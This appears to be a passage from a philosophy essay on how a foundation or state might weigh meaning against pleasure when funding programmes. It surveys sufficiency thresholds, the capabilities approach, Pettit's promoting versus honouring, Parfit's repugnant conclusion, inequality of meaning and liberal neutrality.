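The foundation could treat meaning as one term in a sum. If a unit of meaning counts the same as a unit of pleasure, the heating comes first with 24, followed by the masterclasses with 22 and the workshop with 21. If meaning counts double, the masterclasses come first with 36, and the other two tie on 34. The foundation would have to state its exchange rate between meaning and pleasure, which is useful because critics could then argue about it. But nobody has found a way to show that a rate is correct, and the foundation would still face the difficulties of measuring meaning in units and not counting the same good twice.

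A second design gives meaning absolute priority, so that pleasure matters only when two programmes produce equal amounts of meaning. The foundation then chooses the masterclasses without having to state an exchange rate between meaning and pleasure. John Stuart Mill similarly thought that people who know both higher and lower pleasures would not give up the higher for any quantity of the lower. But the design looks much worse if the heating would save a thousand people from being cold every winter and the masterclasses would add a hundredth of a unit of meaning to one violinist's life, because the foundation would still have to fund the masterclasses.

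The foundation could instead try to bring everyone up to a threshold of enough meaning. If 5 is enough, it should build the workshop, which is the only programme that raises anyone to that level. Frankfurt defended a similar view about money in 1987, arguing that what matters morally is whether people have enough, not whether some have more than others. Taken literally, this view puts too much weight on reaching the threshold, because moving one person from 4.9 to 5 would be better than moving a thousand people from 1 to 4. The foundation can avoid this by trying to reduce the total shortfall, which would favour the thousand.

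The theory must also decide whether the threshold applies to whole lives or to periods within them. Most people would rather have a small pleasure tomorrow than have had a great one yesterday. Metz argues that meaning is different, using an example from Thomas Hurka. You wake up in hospital with temporary amnesia and learn that you are either a scientist who made a major discovery last year or one who will make a minor discovery next year. You would probably hope to be the first. If past meaning counts like this, the joiner may already have had enough, after forty years of good work and a happy marriage, even though his present life scores only 2. A threshold for whole lives would then give the foundation no reason to build his workshop. It would be more humane to apply the threshold to the years he has left, or to count his loneliness as a reason in itself to build it.

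Finally, the foundation could secure the conditions for a meaningful life and let the villagers choose. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have defended this approach to human development. They focus on what people are able to do and be, because someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could have eaten. The foundation might divide its budget between the violinist and the joiner. She might choose lessons, while he might prefer a warm house to a room full of teenagers. This design doesn't need a common score, and it suits theories on which different things are meaningful for different people. It also fits Wolf's hybrid view, since a workshop that the joiner didn't care about would add little meaning to his life.

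But leaving the choice to people doesn't remove the need for judgments about value. The foundation still has to decide which conditions to secure, and it would hardly treat a library and a betting shop as equally important. People can also use their freedom to join a cult. The case for letting them choose is strongest when the options are only partly comparable, as medicine and fiction seemed to be, because the foundation then has no better answer to impose. Where one life is clearly worse than the alternatives, as when a person has no company and nothing worth doing, adding a threshold helps because it picks out the people whose need is easiest to recognise.

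### Goods to honour and goods to promote

All four designs treat meaning, or the opportunity for it, as something to produce. Philip Pettit distinguishes *promoting* a value from *honouring* it. Suppose someone decides that it matters most that people understand the history of their species and the universe. She would honour this value by devoting her own life to understanding these things. Promoting it would mean trying to bring about as much understanding as possible, even if her campaigning left her no time to study. Pettit, a consequentialist, thinks promoting is the right response to any value.

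T. M. Scanlon disagrees that valuing something always means trying to bring about more of it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he points out that a man who betrayed a friend to make several new ones would not be showing how much he valued friendship. The same is true if he did it so that other people would have more friends. Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that different things call for different attitudes. We respect or love people, appreciate works of art and use tools, and wanting more of something is only one way of valuing it.

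A promoter can reply that betrayal is very bad, so the man's plan makes the world worse. This answers Scanlon's example, but not a case in which one betrayal would prevent five others that are just as bad. There, the worse betrayal is, the more reason a promoter has to commit one. She can add, as Railton would, that people who are ready to betray their friends for the greater good don't have real friends, so a loyal disposition produces more friendship overall. She is probably right, but her reply makes the wrongness of the betrayal depend on its effect on the total, and the friend would have a complaint even if the total rose.

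Planners can honour values as well as promote them. Suppose a council could reduce loneliness by spreading a false rumour that would end one close friendship but lead five isolated people to meet. A council that honoured friendship would refuse and open a café instead. Honouring friendship limits how the council may promote it, but still allows the council to create opportunities for more friendships.

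A related question is whether people should promote excellence impartially. Metz describes a talented couple who calculate that they would produce slightly more excellence in total if the wife stayed at home to support her husband's career. He thinks her life would be more meaningful if she developed her own talents. Wells shares this reaction but distrusts it, because the example resembles an old pattern of wives giving up their careers, and he is less inclined to react the same way when the example involves two teammates. Metz answers by reversing the couple's roles, and by comparing a pianist with the person who pushes the piano onto the stage. But he accepts that pushing the piano has real meaning, and that someone who could produce far more excellence by helping another person should help.

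The pianist example is persuasive, though partly because pushing a piano takes so little skill. If Metz is right, a planner and the people she plans for can have different aims. Suppose the wife could add 10 units of excellence to her own life or 11 to her husband's, and that excellence she makes possible in him adds half as much meaning to her life as her own would. Her life gains 10 units of meaning if she develops her own talents and 5.5 if she supports him. But supporting him also adds 11 units to his life, which makes 16.5 for the couple. A planner who wanted the largest total would ask her to support him, even if her talents were somewhat greater than his. As with the neighbours' laundry, adding up meaning across lives creates a bias towards having people serve each other, because the total counts the same achievement for both the person who makes it and the person who helps.

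### Many lives

Some decisions affect how many people will ever live. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit imagines a series of populations, each larger but worse off than the last. If only total wellbeing matters, the best could be Z, an enormous population whose lives are only just worth living. The ecstasies in such a life might barely make up for its agonies, or the life might be "painless but drab". Parfit called this result the *repugnant conclusion*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives his original formulation: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal.

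Maximising total meaning leads to the same problem as maximising total pleasure. Ten billion lives with 100 units of meaning each add up to a trillion units, and a trillion and one lives with 1 unit each add up to slightly more. A planner who wants the most total meaning should therefore prefer the second population, even though each person in it might do only one small thing that matters in their lifetime.

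Stevenson uses the same figures for well-being to test his own theory. He calls whoever brought the larger population into existence Citizen Z. This person would cause more well-being than Marie Curie or Martin Luther King did and would apparently have a more meaningful life than either. Stevenson replies that people imagine the lives in Z as worse than they would be, because they picture war and hunger, which may make a life not worth living. He asks us to picture an ordinary suburban life instead, with an average job, some losses and recoveries, and perhaps children. If a life like that has 1 unit of well-being, creating a world of such lives no longer seems meaningless.

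This reply shows at most that Citizen Z's life would have *some* meaning. Stevenson's theory implies that it would have more meaning than the life of someone who created ten billion flourishing people, and that is no easier to accept if the suburbs are better. He might do better to deny that creating people promotes their well-being, since nobody is worse off for not having existed. Parents would then, plausibly, gain meaning from bringing up their children but not from having them.

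A planner could also count only the meaning above some level, for example by subtracting 5 from every life's score. A huge population of people with 1 unit each would then lower the total, but so would a person who scores 4, whose life may be decent. Adding a hundred people who score 4 would lower the total by 100, while adding one person who scores −20 would lower it by only 25. The planner would therefore have to prefer creating the one terrible life. Gustaf Arrhenius has called this type of result the *sadistic conclusion*.

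Parfit suggested that some goods are so much better than others that no quantity of the others can make up for losing them. His example was a single person who could live either for another hundred years of extremely high quality, the *Century of Ecstasy*, or for ever with only muzak and potatoes to enjoy, the *Drab Eternity*. Parfit thought that although every day of the Drab Eternity would have some value, no amount of it could be as good as the Century of Ecstasy. If this is right, a population that has Mozart's music and deep friendships could be better than a population of any size whose lives are all drab.

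In a 2005 article, *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz worked out what such a view implies. Imagine a long series of goods, starting with the best music and ending with muzak, in which each is only slightly worse than the one before. If a larger quantity of the next good could always make up for the small loss in quality, then enough muzak would be at least as good as the best music. Anyone who denies this must accept that somewhere in the series there are two neighbouring goods, almost equal in quality, such that enough of the better one outweighs any quantity of the other. They also proved that even if the smallest amount of the first good in the series outweighs any amount of the last, no two neighbours need to be related in that more extreme way.

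It is hard to say where the break would come between great music and music that is nearly as great. But the argument assumes that we can compare any quantity of one good with any quantity of the next. If some of these comparisons have no answer, as with medicine and fiction, the chain can fail without a sharp break anywhere. A planner could then reject the drab population without being able to say which of many intermediate populations is best. That inability seems easier to accept than the repugnant conclusion, and much easier to accept than giving any trace of meaning priority over any amount of comfort.

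### Is unequal meaning unjust?

Persson and Savulescu think that large differences in how meaningful people's lives are are morally unjustifiable. On their view, a life gains meaning from the value a person intentionally produces for herself or others. How much she can produce depends heavily on her genes, her birthplace and whether she avoids serious accidents, and nobody deserves their luck in these things. Choosing badly doesn't always remove the injustice. If a woman gives up immediate rewards for a long-term project and an unforeseeable illness then ruins it, she didn't choose the less meaningful life that results.

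Persson and Savulescu's examples of very meaningful lives include those of Shakespeare, Newton and the Buddha. It would be strange to regret Shakespeare's advantage over his neighbours, because he gained it by writing plays that have benefited millions of other people. Persson and Savulescu don't want to level anyone down. They note that nihilism would remove the inequality by making every life meaningless, and they treat this as a drawback. It seems unjust, though, that another child with similar gifts never learned to read. That complaint is about a lack of opportunity, and a planner can respond to it by building schools and treating diseases, as Persson and Savulescu recommend, without trying to make lives equally meaningful.

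Persson and Savulescu offer the cosmic point of view as consolation for the inequality that remains. The difference between Plato's achievements and anyone else's is almost nothing when measured against billions of years and an immense universe. This may comfort people who envy Plato, but it is less suitable for a woman whose disability has kept her from doing anything she values, since thinking about the universe doesn't make her loss any smaller in her own life. Persson and Savulescu themselves say that people probably need the local point of view to do anything about injustice.

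The theory of meaning also affects how easily a planner could reduce the inequality. A government can transfer income, but on a welfarist theory it can't transfer meaning, because a person gains meaning by helping others, not by receiving help. If volunteers cooked and cleaned for the retired joiner, their lives would become more meaningful, but his would not. He would need people to help, such as apprentices he could teach.

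### Should the state take sides?

A foundation can choose its own ideals because nobody has to support it, but a state taxes people who disagree about the good life and can punish those who disobey. Ronald Dworkin argued in "Liberalism" (1978) that a government treats its citizens as equals only if its decisions are, as far as possible, independent of any particular view of what makes life good. This principle of *neutrality* allows a government to subsidise medicine over mountaineering because people need doctors, but not because doctors have more meaningful lives.

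Measures of felt meaning don't necessarily avoid this problem. People apply their own standards when they answer the worthwhile question, but that doesn't make it neutral to maximise their answers. A government that set out to raise the average might end up promoting religion, or even obedience to a leader, among citizens who had good reasons to reject both.

Joseph Raz rejects neutrality. In *The Morality of Freedom* he argues that governments should help people live autonomously, but that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. A state therefore has no reason to preserve worthless options, though it should usually avoid coercion, because coercion invades autonomy even when its aim is good. Since Raz thinks many incompatible ways of life are valuable, his state would support a wide range of them without ranking them all.

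In practice the two views can lead to similar policies. Dworkin later defended public funding for the arts because it gives people a rich culture to draw on, which he thought required no judgment that opera is better than football. His argument probably does rely on such judgments, because a culture can be rich in many ways and a ministry has to choose which to fund. Even so, funding a theatre is different from forcing people to attend.

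Whether force could make a life more meaningful depends on the theory of meaning. On Wolf's view, a man who sits through compulsory concerts without caring about music gains no meaning from them. An objectivist who doesn't require people to care has to admit that coercion sometimes works, as it did for Landau's conscript. She needs a separate argument against it, such as the value of autonomy or the likelihood that officials will be wrong about which lives are worth living. Officials would often have to choose between lives that even a careful person can't rank, and the people they coerced would have to live with any mistakes.

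Children are the hardest case for neutrality because they don't yet have views of their own to respect. A school that teaches carpentry, biology and the violin gives its pupils more lives to choose from than one that teaches only scripture or only accountancy. But no timetable has room for everything, so the adults who draw it up have to decide which subjects are worth teaching.
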